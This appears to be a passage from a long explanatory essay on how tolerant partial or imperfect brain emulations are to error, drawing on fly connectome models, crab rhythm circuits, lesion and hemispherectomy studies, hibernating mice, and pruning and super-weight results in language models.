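A network can keep its activity in the normal range and still compute the wrong thing. Swapping the outputs of the sugar-sensing and bitter-sensing neurons in a copied fly brain might hardly change its overall firing rate, but the copy would try to eat bitter food and refuse sugar. Scaling down all excitation, which can stop a seizure, would not fix this, because there is no excess activity to remove. Once modellers have stabilised a partial emulation, its behaviour depends on whether the remaining errors cancel or compound.

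### How errors grow from one step to the next

Suppose that the brain works in steps of a few milliseconds and that the copy makes a small new error at each step. The copy also begins each step from a state that earlier errors have already pushed off course. Let e(n) be the total error after n steps, ε the new error at each step, and λ the factor by which the network multiplies the error it already has:

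e(n) = λ × e(n−1) + ε

Suppose each step adds an error ε of 1 per cent. If λ is 0.8, the network removes a fifth of its existing error at every step, so the total levels off at 5 per cent, where the error removed equals the error added. If λ is 1, the errors add up to 50 per cent after 50 steps, which take a quarter of a second at five milliseconds each. If λ is 1.1, the total exceeds 1,000 per cent after 50 steps, and the copy's state bears no relation to the state it should be in.

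A copy's error can also level off, a possibility that the LessWrong commenter who expected either rapid divergence or a near-perfect copy left out. Negative feedback stops errors from growing indefinitely but does not remove them. If 80 per cent of the existing error carries over at each step (λ = 0.8) and each step adds a new error of 5 per cent, the total settles at 25 per cent. The copy would stay noticeably wrong, but it would be no worse after an hour than after a second.

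These totals assume that every new error pushes in the same direction. Random errors of the same typical size partly cancel. After 50 steps they total about 1.7 per cent when λ is 0.8, 7 per cent when λ is 1 and 256 per cent when λ is 1.1. Noise therefore averages out fairly well when λ is 1 or less, but a network with λ above 1 amplifies random errors too.

λ is easy to confuse with w, the net feedback that determines whether a network seizes. w describes the growth of total activity, whereas λ describes the growth of a difference between two states, and λ can exceed 1 while total activity stays level. The self-balancing networks of van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky behave this way. Their average firing rates are steady, but moving a single spike soon leads to a completely different sequence of spikes.

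### Circuits that pull errors back

λ also depends on what kind of error it is. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a network returns after a disturbance. Take two groups of neurons, each of which excites itself and inhibits the other. The circuit settles with one group active and the other quiet, which could represent a choice between going left and going right. If the left group leads by 40 spikes per second and an error cuts the lead to 35, the left group suppresses its rival again and the lead recovers, so λ is below 1. An error large enough to put the right group ahead has a very different result, because the circuit then completes the switch. Attractors erase small errors and turn a few large ones into a clean move to the wrong state. For an agent, that would mean a wrong choice, but still a definite one.

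In 2010 Michael London and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of living rats' cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They estimated that an extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to, so λ is far above 1 for the exact sequence of spikes. They calculated that the resulting fluctuations in a neuron's voltage are pure noise, and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, which don't depend on the timing of any one spike.

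That result came from working rat brains, so misplacing individual spikes need not make an emulation break down. The emulation does need a λ below 1 for the patterns of firing that control behaviour.

It is less settled how much precise timing matters. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from the same area in mice that were using their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Strong input can evidently keep a network's spikes precisely timed when the network would lose that timing on its own. Very small disturbances can also affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites experiments in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of a single neuron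 in this area, although the stimulation produced a rapid train of spikes rather than a single spike.

### A fly brain with one free parameter

The best evidence on how much error a whole brain's wiring can tolerate comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly using a traced connectome. The model treats every cell as the same leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whatever its real shape or chemistry. Software predicted which transmitter each neuron releases, and that prediction determines whether the neuron's connections excite or inhibit. A connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, the voltage change that one synapse produces.

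That constant is the model's only free parameter. The researchers chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. No neuron fires until an experimenter stimulates part of the network, so the model avoids the runaway activity that Huang and colleagues encountered.

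Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. Of these predictions, 106 came from an experiment that used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and tested whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about 4. It was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no movement every time would have been correct for 92. Excluding this experiment, the accuracy is 84 per cent, which is a fairer figure for a model that uses the same crude neuron throughout.

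When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 responded in every simulation with the true connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with the weights shuffled among the connections. This shows that the wiring matters, but the comparison probably favours the real connectome. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that modellers often tune the unmeasured settings until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the scrambled versions. Shiu and colleagues had set their free parameter using this same MN9 response, and some of the shuffled brains might have driven MN9 with a different value.

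The model also remains accurate despite large errors in overall strength. Accuracy was 85 per cent with the free parameter lowered by 30 per cent and 88 per cent with it raised by 30 per cent, although the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate. When inhibition was made 50 per cent weaker or stronger relative to excitation, accuracy was 88 or 89 per cent.

Part of the reason is that errors have little time to grow. Activity passes from the taste neurons through a few others to the muscles, and it stops when the stimulus does. Even with λ at 1.1, a new error of 1 per cent at each of five steps adds up to only about 6 per cent.

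An error in the sign of a connection does much more harm. Shiu and colleagues treat glutamate as inhibitory, and when they made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. The rate of false alarms in the light experiment also rose from 1 to 16 per cent. The model kept many of its other abilities, including its feeding response to sugar, so a wrong sign doesn't always ruin a network. Proponents of the danger argument imagine something similar, a system that stays capable while its motives are distorted, although this example involves only a feeding response.

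Two of the failures come from what the model leaves out. In real flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend. The model got this wrong, probably because Phantom works by removing inhibition. It inhibits another neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. Since no model neuron fires at rest, Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing. A second cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies, but silencing it in the model did not reproduce this. The researchers suspected that Usnea releases neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model lacks. In flies, they knocked down a gene in Usnea alone that is needed to make neuropeptides, and this had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells.

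The accuracy figure understates how much both gaps matter for an agent. Holding back one action while preparing another requires standing inhibition, and changes of mood or need depend heavily on neuromodulators. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do poorly in circuits that rely on either.

### Whether the fly model does more than reflexes

By the standards of the devaluation test, the model's feeding response is reflexive, even though extending a feeding tube towards sugar looks purposeful and the model responds on the correct side. It activates MN9 more strongly on the side opposite the stimulated neurons, in line with how real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

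The model does not include hunger. In a living fly, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they contact, so a modeller could imitate it by turning the sugar signal up or down. The model's response would then depend on simulated hunger, but still not on the response's outcome. If extending the proboscis never led to food, the model would go on extending it forever, because none of its connections change with experience. Engineers have since connected the model to a simulated body, but a body alone does not enable it to learn from the results of its actions.

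So a crude copy of a brain can keep its reflexes instead of falling silent or having seizures. But reflexes are the easiest behavior to preserve. An agent also has to keep activity going after a stimulus stops, to remember where it is and what it was doing. That activity circulates in loops, so an error can pass through the same loop thousands of times.

### Many ways to make the same rhythm

Shiu and colleagues could use a single neuron model for every cell partly because many different settings give the same result. Biologists call this degeneracy, and the standard example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs. One of its two rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, has three phases. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* describes how three pacemaker neurons fire in bursts and inhibit two other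 types of cell, which fire in turn when the inhibition lifts.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different synaptic strengths and cell properties. Roughly 2 per cent produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals, and some versions with almost identical rhythms had very different parameters. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the parameters that shape the rhythm differ two- to sixfold between real crabs. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), the neurons in every simulated circuit fire in the same order, although 7 of the circuits' 15 parameters range over more than 94 per cent of the values allowed.

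Degeneracy helps a partial emulation because a copy can work without matching the original's parameters. But in the same simulations, about 98% of circuits with randomly chosen parameters fail, and those that work have parameters that suit one another.

Suppose a cell has two properties, a and b, and works as long as a × b lies between 11 and 13. A cell with a = 2 and b = 6 works. An error that doubles a and halves b leaves the product at 12 and does no harm. If a measurement instead overestimates both by 10 per cent, the product is about 14.5 and the cell fails. The second error is much smaller, but it does harm because both changes raise the product. In realistic models, too, a few combinations of parameters matter a great deal while most hardly matter, and no one can tell which errors are serious from their size alone.

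In the same example, averaging the two working cells gives a = 4 and b = 4, whose product is 16, so the average cell does not work. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with a realistic model neuron. They varied its ion channels at random and kept the versions that fired one spike per burst. A neuron with the average properties of that group fired three spikes per burst. Averaging may be one reason for Emma's dysfunction in Bradley and Saad's story, since the engineers began with parameters averaged over thousands of people. A project that cannot measure a cell would often do better to copy all the properties of one real cell of the same type than to use the mean of many.

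Wiring may not be the most sensitive part of a circuit, which is also a problem for emulation. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that in a model of the same crab circuit, with three cells and seven synapses, the rhythm withstands changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels. A connectome gives information about synapses but very little about ion channels. However, a three-cell rhythm generator is a special case, and a circuit that stores memories in its synapses might well show the reverse.

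Even a copy that works may fail under conditions that its builders never tried. Marder and colleagues subjected crabs' pyloric circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. The rhythm survived large changes in every animal, but extreme ones made it crash, exposing differences between animals that their normal rhythms had hidden. An emulation would not be physically heated, but it may encounter stress, fatigue or unfamiliar surroundings, all of which change the brain's chemistry. Two emulations that behave identically in a quiet laboratory could therefore fail in different ways outside it.

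### How much a connectome leaves open

Different settings can produce the same behaviour, but one wiring diagram can also produce many behaviours depending on its settings. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much uncertainty this creates. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand for a real brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual cells, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. They adjusted the student until it matched the recorded activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether the rest matched as well.

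With the connectome and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, which it could not do without the connectome. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that the neurons produce together, rather than on the size of the network. If a million neurons mostly rise and fall in ten patterns, recording a small number of them may be enough to capture those patterns. These results held in models of a fly larva's movement circuit and of the adult fly's sense of direction, among others.

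This is encouraging for anyone who wants to emulate an animal and can record from its living brain before mapping it. It is less encouraging for a project that starts from a preserved brain, which has no activity to record. Such a project would have to use recordings from other brains or choose settings that make the emulation perform well. The second method can work. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the fly's visual wiring, trained the unknown settings on a visual task, and predicted responses reported in 26 earlier studies. They also found that this approach is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in brains.

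Good performance can also hide errors that cancel each other. Liu used a connectome to wire a model of the fly's mushroom body, where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment, and tried 200 combinations of seven unmeasured parameters. The model learned sixty smells one after another, and Liu scored it on how many it still remembered correctly at the end.

Scrambling the connections from the smell neurons to the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main cells, had no clear effect in 99 per cent of the combinations. Mixing up the pathways for reward and punishment did much more harm. In 88 per cent of the 95 combinations where the real wiring learned well, it clearly beat the mixed-up version.

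The problem came from one of the unmeasured settings, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a particular subtype. The model learned well when this share was low, so tuning for good performance favoured low values. In imaging of real flies, the share is about 44 per cent, and at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Real flies do learn, so something else in the model must be wrong, and the unrealistically low share had compensated for that error.

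Correcting one error could therefore make an emulation worse. This complicates the idea of a single dangerous level of fidelity between a crude model and a faithful one. An emulation might start and stop working several times as its data improve, and the project would probably have to retune it after each correction.

### The fly's compass

A fly's sense of direction is a good test case because it involves a loop that has to keep running without input. The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) describes a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain in which a single peak of activity moves around as the fly turns. The position of the peak represents the fly's heading. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues study three groups of cells that connect this heading signal to the system for walking.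 The fly uses these cells to correct its course when it strays from its goal.

Remembering a heading requires a ring attractor, which is much more delicate than a network that chooses between left and right. The network should quickly correct errors that distort the peak, so λ for those errors must be well below 1. But λ for movement round the ring must be almost exactly 1, because if the network pulled the peak towards a favoured direction, the fly would forget which way it was facing. If λ is 0.95, a stored deviation from the favoured direction shrinks to 13 per cent of its size within 40 steps.

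Real wiring can produce a working compass, even though it looks too irregular to meet such a strict requirement. In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) built one from the raw connectome by tuning parameters for whole cell types rather than for individual neurons or synapses. It held a heading and updated it correctly at a range of turning speeds. Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025) found that the head-direction cells of mice are individually disorderly, and built network models in which such cells still produce orderly behaviour as a group. Irregular wiring is evidently not a problem if the irregularities offset one another, and a connectome preserves them. The overall layout still matters, since Liu found that a compass model needed the real layout to sustain a peak of activity, whichever method Liu used to choose the unmeasured settings.

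Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, report much less reassuring results. They trained networks on the compass wiring of four flies, with 409 to 434 neurons each. The 36 networks that trained successfully held a heading to within 0.3 to 1.6 degrees over 40 steps. When they changed all the weights by 1 per cent, in networks from each fly, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. A 2 per cent change raised it to between 20 and 51 degrees, where guessing would give 90.

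When they also moved the trained settings from one fly's wiring to another's, the error was 82 to 92 degrees, about as bad as guessing. Some networks failed even on a second version of their own fly's connectome, which differed only by including weak connections that the first version omitted. The researchers then refitted about 30 numbers, one for each cell type, in networks trained with added noise.

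| New wiring | Median error before refitting | Median error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering of connections | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different synapse-detection software | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

Changing the software did about as much damage as changing the animal. Typical firing rates may carry over from one individual to another, but the fine settings of a memory circuit apparently do not, so a project would have to fit them to its particular connectome. Duan and colleagues did this, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

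The rest of the conflict may come from how precise the researchers trained their networks to be. Yad and Nabila trained most of their networks for accuracy alone. The networks they trained with noise were less precise but tolerated changes to their weights better. Training with the most noise raised a network's error on its own wiring from 0.6 to 21 degrees. Cutting all the weights by 5 per cent then left the error at 22 degrees, compared with 67 degrees for networks trained without noise.

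Real flies seem to have the rougher kind of compass and to correct it by sight. Yad and Nabila analysed recordings from 15 flies and found that, after 40 seconds, the mean squared change in the gap between the compass and the fly's true heading was about eight times as large in darkness as with a bright landmark in view. Each look at the landmark reduces the error, which lowers λ for the fly and its surroundings together, even if the circuit alone cannot lower it. An emulation with working senses could correct its errors in the same way, so testing it in an empty virtual room would make it look less capable than it is.

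The effect of a faulty compass on an agent depends on the kind of fault. A fly whose compass is always 30 degrees off would walk steadily in the wrong direction, and an observer might think it had a different goal. If the compass drifts at random, the fly wanders, and its behaviour looks aimless even though its goal has not changed.

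## What survives when parts of a network are removed

A faulty compass circuit still has all its neurons, but a partial emulation will also lack some parts altogether. Huang and colleagues' model, for example, lacked more than three quarters of the fly's neurons. Engineers say a system degrades gracefully if it gets gradually worse as it loses parts, instead of working normally up to some point and then failing outright. Brains often degrade gracefully, and ordinary statistics explains much of this.

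### Averaging over many neurons

Suppose that N neurons all signal the same quantity s, such as the speed of a moving object, each with independent random noise of typical size σ. Their average carries the same signal, but the noise in it shrinks to σ/√N:

signal-to-noise ratio = s × √N / σ

If half the neurons die, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to √0.5, or about 71 per cent, of its old value. Losing 90 per cent of them leaves 32 per cent, and losing 99 per cent leaves 10 per cent. Real neurons share some of their noise because they share inputs, which makes the proportional loss even smaller. If a tenth of the noise variance is common to all the cells, averaging cannot remove that part, and cutting a population from 100 cells to 50 lowers the ratio by only 4 per cent.

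However, a neuron that receives these signals adds them instead of averaging them. With half the senders gone, it gets half the input and may never reach its firing threshold. Feedback loops increase the loss. In the earlier example of a network with excitation of 10 and inhibition of 9.1, removing half the cells at random halves both numbers. Net feedback w drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and the gain drops from 10 to 1.8.

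A network that balances itself tolerates the loss of cells much better. In the example with separate excitatory and inhibitory rates, we can represent the loss of half the cells by halving every connection within the network. If each surviving cell still gets the same input from outside, the balance moves from E = 1 and I = 2 to E = 2 and I = 4. Half as many cells fire twice as fast, so the total output does not change. In 2016 David Barrett, Sophie Denève and Christian Machens simulated networks with tightly balanced excitation and inhibition. When some cells were silenced, the others compensated almost at once, without any learning, as long as enough cells remained.

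Removing a single neuron can impair a network if no other cell does the same job. On each side of the fly's brain, the mushroom body has about 2,000 Kenyon cells and one large neuron, APL, that inhibits all of them. In 2014, researchers at Oxford blocked this inhibition and found that flies could still learn to tell very different smells apart, but not similar ones. A copy of the fly's brain that lacked only the two APL neurons would include more than 99.99 per cent of the neurons and could have the same fault.

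### Scattered damage and damage to hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), studied how much it matters which parts of a network are removed. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so a few hubs had a great many links and most nodes had very few.

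In the network with hubs, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the average number of steps between two nodes. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it, and removing about 18 per cent in this way broke the network into fragments. The network without hubs broke up when about 28 per cent of its nodes were removed, and how the researchers chose the nodes hardly mattered. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes behaved like the network with hubs. Removing 2.5 per cent of its nodes at random did not change the average number of steps, while removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled it.

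These results only concern whether a path exists, and a signal can arrive and still be useless. Brains also have less extreme hubs than the internet, because a neuron has room for a limited number of synapses. In 2009 Jeffrey Alstott and colleagues studied something closer to the real case by simulating lesions in a model of the human cortex. They built the model from scans of the long-distance fibres between about a thousand patches of cortex and simulated the activity of each patch. Deleting patches along the midline, or near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, disrupted coordinated activity across both hemispheres, while deleting patches in the areas for basic vision or movement had mostly local effects.

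When mapping errors occur at random points in the tissue, an emulation is more likely to lose long connections than short ones. Suppose that software loses track of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, once in every 100 millimetres on average. A synapse 1 millimetre along the axon then has a 99 per cent chance of staying attached to the right cell. For a synapse 100 millimetres along, which is less than the length of a human brain from front to back, the chance is 37 per cent. The emulation would keep nearly all its local wiring but lose most of the connections between distant regions. Proofreaders could reduce the damage by checking the longest axons first.

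### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley gathered the classic evidence for graceful degradation in a whole animal. For *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he removed parts of rats' cortex, from small patches to more than half of it, and tested the rats in mazes. Rats that had lost more cortex made more errors, and the location of the damage seemed to matter very little. Small lesions did little harm in easy mazes and more in difficult ones. Lashley concluded that large areas of cortex contribute to learning as a whole, and that one part can stand in for another.

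Walter Hunter, another psychologist, offered a different explanation in 1930. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. If it loses one of these senses it can use the others, but a larger lesion is likely to remove more of them. The error count would then rise with the size of the lesion even if every part of the cortex had its own specialised job. Lashley's largest lesions also tended to reach the hippocampus, which lies under the cortex and is needed for rats to learn places.

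Hunter's criticism has held up well, since later researchers using finer lesions and narrower tests found a great deal of specialisation. The rats were still robust, though, because an animal with several ways to reach the food can keep reaching it after losing one. An emulation might benefit in the same way. For the question of agency, the bigger limitation is that running a familiar maze can be a habit. Rats with small lesions in parts of the frontal cortex still press levers but are no longer sensitive to the value of the reward, and Lashley could easily have missed this kind of change by counting errors.

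### People with one hemisphere

In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues published brain scans of six adults who had only one cerebral hemisphere. Surgeons had removed the other to stop severe epilepsy when the patients were between three months and eleven years old. All six spoke and reasoned well enough to take part in ordinary research. The remaining hemisphere contained the same main networks as a typical brain, organised in much the same way, but the connections between networks were stronger. The missing half would normally have been used too, since understanding other people usually recruits matching regions on both sides (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, 2021).

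These people are plainly agents, so half a cortex can be enough for agency. The operation removes only about a tenth of the brain's neurons, because roughly 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. But the cerebellum is not essential either. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without one. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she had married and had a child. The percentage of neurons an emulation includes is evidently a poor guide to what it could do.

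A hemispherectomy is also an unusually favourable kind of damage. Each hemisphere has its own version of nearly every region of the cortex, so the patient keeps one of each. A scan that lost half the cells throughout both hemispheres would lose cells in every region. The patients' age matters too, since a young child's brain reorganises more easily, and disease had often impaired the hemisphere for years before surgeons removed it.

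Adults can do well too. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen et al., 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man who had lost the use of one hemisphere after a massive stroke. Compared with 20 healthy people, he had stronger connections between all seven networks examined in his other hemisphere. However, he had had six years to recover, and one case is little evidence of how often adults recover this well.

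The Wada test, which doctors use to plan epilepsy surgery, disables most of one hemisphere for several minutes, leaving the brain little time to recover lost functions. A doctor injects a sedative into the artery that feeds the front and middle of that hemisphere. The opposite arm goes limp, and if the drug has reached the side that controls language, speech usually stops too. Most patients nevertheless stay awake, and those who can still speak can name objects and follow instructions. Their epilepsy may already have shifted some functions to the other side, and the drug misses the back of the hemisphere. Even so, the test suggests that the other hemisphere can support simple purposeful behaviour without a long period of relearning.

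Half a cortex functions much worse without the rest of the brain. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* describes two patients whose surgeons disconnected the right hemisphere but left it in place with its blood supply. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was 37 per cent of the healthy average in one patient and 76 per cent in the other. Its regions still formed recognisable networks for vision, hearing, movement and attention, but the researchers concluded that it had a lower level of consciousness. Blood flow was also reduced on the side of the cerebellum that normally works with this hemisphere, although the cerebellum itself was not damaged. An emulation of the cortex alone might similarly have the right internal organisation but very little activity.

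### Half the synapses gone

Hemispherectomy removes whole regions. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (*Science*, 2026), Yu-Ju Lin, Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues tested how scattered loss affects memory. They taught mice to associate a certain box with a mild shock and to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then kept the mice in a hibernation-like state for two days by switching on a group of neurons that induces it.

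During artificial hibernation, firing in the mice's hippocampus fell by about 70 per cent. Tanaka explained in Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* that synapses began to disappear within half an hour and more than half had gone within a day. After waking, the mice froze in the shock box and found the pellets as reliably as mice that had not hibernated. Recall even improved in some cases, according to *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), an announcement from WPI-IIIS, a Japanese sleep institute that took part in the study.

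The memories did depend on the hippocampus, because they disappeared in other mice when the team destroyed part of it after training (*Putting mice into hibernation causes a major loss of synapses*, 2026). The timing fits earlier work described in Stanford News' *Brain connections last as long as the memories they store*. Mice lose a new memory if surgery disrupts the hippocampus within about a month of learning, but keep it if the surgery comes later, because by then the memory has moved to the cortex. Scattered loss of half the synapses therefore spared memories that destroying part of the hippocampus could erase.

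The mice tended to keep two arrangements of synapses: single output terminals that contact several receiving cells, and tight clusters of synapses belonging to the same memory. Mackenzie (2026), in *How memories may survive hibernation*, calls these arrangements connection hubs. Large synapses were as likely to disappear as small ones, which surprised neuroscientists, who had expected the large ones to hold long-term memories.

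To test whether the clusters mattered, the team kept other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. These mice also lost many synapses, but their clusters broke up and their memories did not survive. Lin told the trade magazine GEN that the team has found a correlation between clusters and memory but has not proved a cause. The team's data files label the drug CytoD, the usual abbreviation for cytochalasin D, which prevents cells from building the internal scaffolding that new synapses need. The mice may therefore have forgotten because their synapses could not grow back, whatever happened to the clusters. The files also list memory tests on anaesthetised mice without the drug, a comparison that could separate the two explanations.

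The experiment is also only weak evidence that a brain can run on half its synapses, because the mice were torpid and did nothing while the synapses were missing. The loss was temporary, and many synapses reappeared in their old places after the mice woke. The team compared the hippocampus's maps of space on days 1 and 2 with its maps on days 10 and 11, by which time much of the wiring could have returned. So the remaining half held enough information for a living brain to restore the memories. A project whose scan missed half the synapses might be able to do the same, but only if it knew the rules by which synapses grow back.

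### Small strokes and dementia

Where a stroke occurs can matter more than its size. In 2021 Nick Weaver and colleagues pooled scans from 2,950 stroke patients and found that damage in the left frontal and temporal lobes, the left thalamus and the right parietal lobe was most strongly associated with later cognitive impairment. Some people have a single small artery that feeds the middle of the thalamus on both sides. A clot in this artery destroys well under 1 per cent of the brain but can leave a person almost impossible to rouse and, after waking, forgetful and apathetic.

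Most people disabled by a stroke keep their agency. A person who loses language still wants things and tries to get them, often ingeniously. A random gap of the same size in an emulation would probably remove a skill too, though there is a small chance it would remove a part that everything else depends on.

Dementia is closer to Lin and colleagues' experiment, because synapses disappear over wide areas. Doctors distinguish mild cognitive impairment, in which memory has declined but the person still manages alone, from dementia, in which the decline interferes with daily life. In 2007 Stephen Scheff and colleagues counted synapses in part of the hippocampus of people who had died at different stages of decline. Compared with people who had neither condition, those with mild cognitive impairment had 18 per cent fewer synapses and those with mild Alzheimer's disease had 55 per cent fewer.

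The second figure is about the same as the loss in the hibernating mice, but the outcome is very different. In Alzheimer's disease the synapses do not return, and the disease also kills neurons and fills others with tangled protein. Scheff and colleagues were also comparing different people, so their figures do not show how disabling synapse loss alone would be. The order in which abilities fail may be more useful for thinking about emulations. Behaviour that has to stay coherent over days fails long before behaviour that has to stay coherent for only a minute. People with mild Alzheimer's disease forget appointments and need help with money, but they hold conversations, make requests and walk to the kitchen when they want tea.

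### Pruned and rounded language models

Researchers can change any connection in an artificial neural network exactly and then restore it, which nobody could do in a brain. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers routinely remove weights or store them less precisely to make models cheaper to run.

Engineers can remove 30 to 50 per cent of a pretrained model's weights without retraining it, if they delete the smallest first, according to a 2023 finding cited by Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Past a certain point, performance collapses quickly. Storing weights less precisely works even better than deleting them. Sixteen bits per weight was long the usual precision, but in August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights stored at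 little more than four bits each, which allows sixteen different values. In *Cherry on Top*, Cui and Wang (2024) reported a three-bit model that performed about as well as the 16-bit original, though they kept a small set of critical weights at high precision.

Those few critical weights are the language model's version of hubs. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one particular weight to zero made Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, produce gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight, and found no more than six in any model they examined. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on more models, and the table gives some results from both papers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as guessing among ten equally likely words. The questions are easy science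 questions with four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Questions right before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 super weight | 5.7, then 1,211 | 75%, then 40% |
| Llama-7B | 7,000 other large weights | 5.7, then 6.1 | 75%, then 75% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.1, then 47,951 | 61%, then 27% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.6, then 42,024 | 73%, then 61% |
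| Llama-3.2-3B | The 2 largest weights | 9.5, then 9.5 | 74%, then 75% |

The super weight matters because it produces one enormous value early in the model, which then passes unchanged through all the later layers whatever the prompt. One of its effects is to lower the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned 81 per cent to "cold". Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 per cent. When Yu and colleagues restored the enormous value but left the weight at zero, they recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must do something else too.

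Researchers have not found this weakness in every model. Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect in five newer models, but they had picked the weights by size alone. That method can miss a super weight, since the one in Llama-7B is not the model's largest weight. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, used a better method on mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks. Three stayed coherent without their suspected super weights, but Qwen3-MoE did not. Wesel suspects that training the subnetworks to share the work evenly keeps any one weight from becoming indispensable, but has not tested this. Even so, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a very small number of whole subnetworks that play a pivotal role in such models.

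OLMo-7B still answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly after its ability to predict text had collapsed. Qwen3-MoE also scored above chance on a test of general knowledge while writing nonsense. Both tests only compared the probabilities of a few fixed answers. A damaged network can therefore retain knowledge that a test can detect but be unable to produce a usable sequence of outputs. A partial emulation might likewise have many working circuits but no coherent behaviour.

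A brain is very unlikely to have a single synapse as critical as a super weight, since synapses come and go all the time. But an emulation has parameters that apply to every cell, such as the calcium level in the rat cortex model, where a small increase turned normal activity into synchronised bursts. Setting one of these parameters wrongly could ruin the whole emulation. There are only a few of them, so they would be among the first things to check.

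### Why a flawed copy differs from a damaged brain

A stroke or an operation leaves much of the brain unchanged. The surviving cells still have ion channels and synapses that suit one another, which matters greatly when only certain combinations work. An emulation could include every region but get every cell slightly wrong, a condition that no patient quite has.

Storing a language model's weights coarsely is probably the nearest equivalent to measuring synapses imprecisely. Suppose that a model's weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1, and that an engineer rounds each to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values between −3 and 3. The values are 0.4 apart, so the typical error is about 0.12, or 12 per cent of the typical weight. A large network can work well with nearly every connection off by about that much. Synapses may be no more precise than that. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and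 colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that each one stores about 4.7 bits, or 26 distinguishable strengths. Measuring synapses much more finely might improve an emulation very little.

Rounding errors are unusually harmless, though, because they are random and mostly cancel when a cell adds up its inputs. Copying errors will often push in the same direction, because emulation projects take the settings for whole types of cell from a few measurements. An engineer who rounds a language model can also check the result against the original weights.

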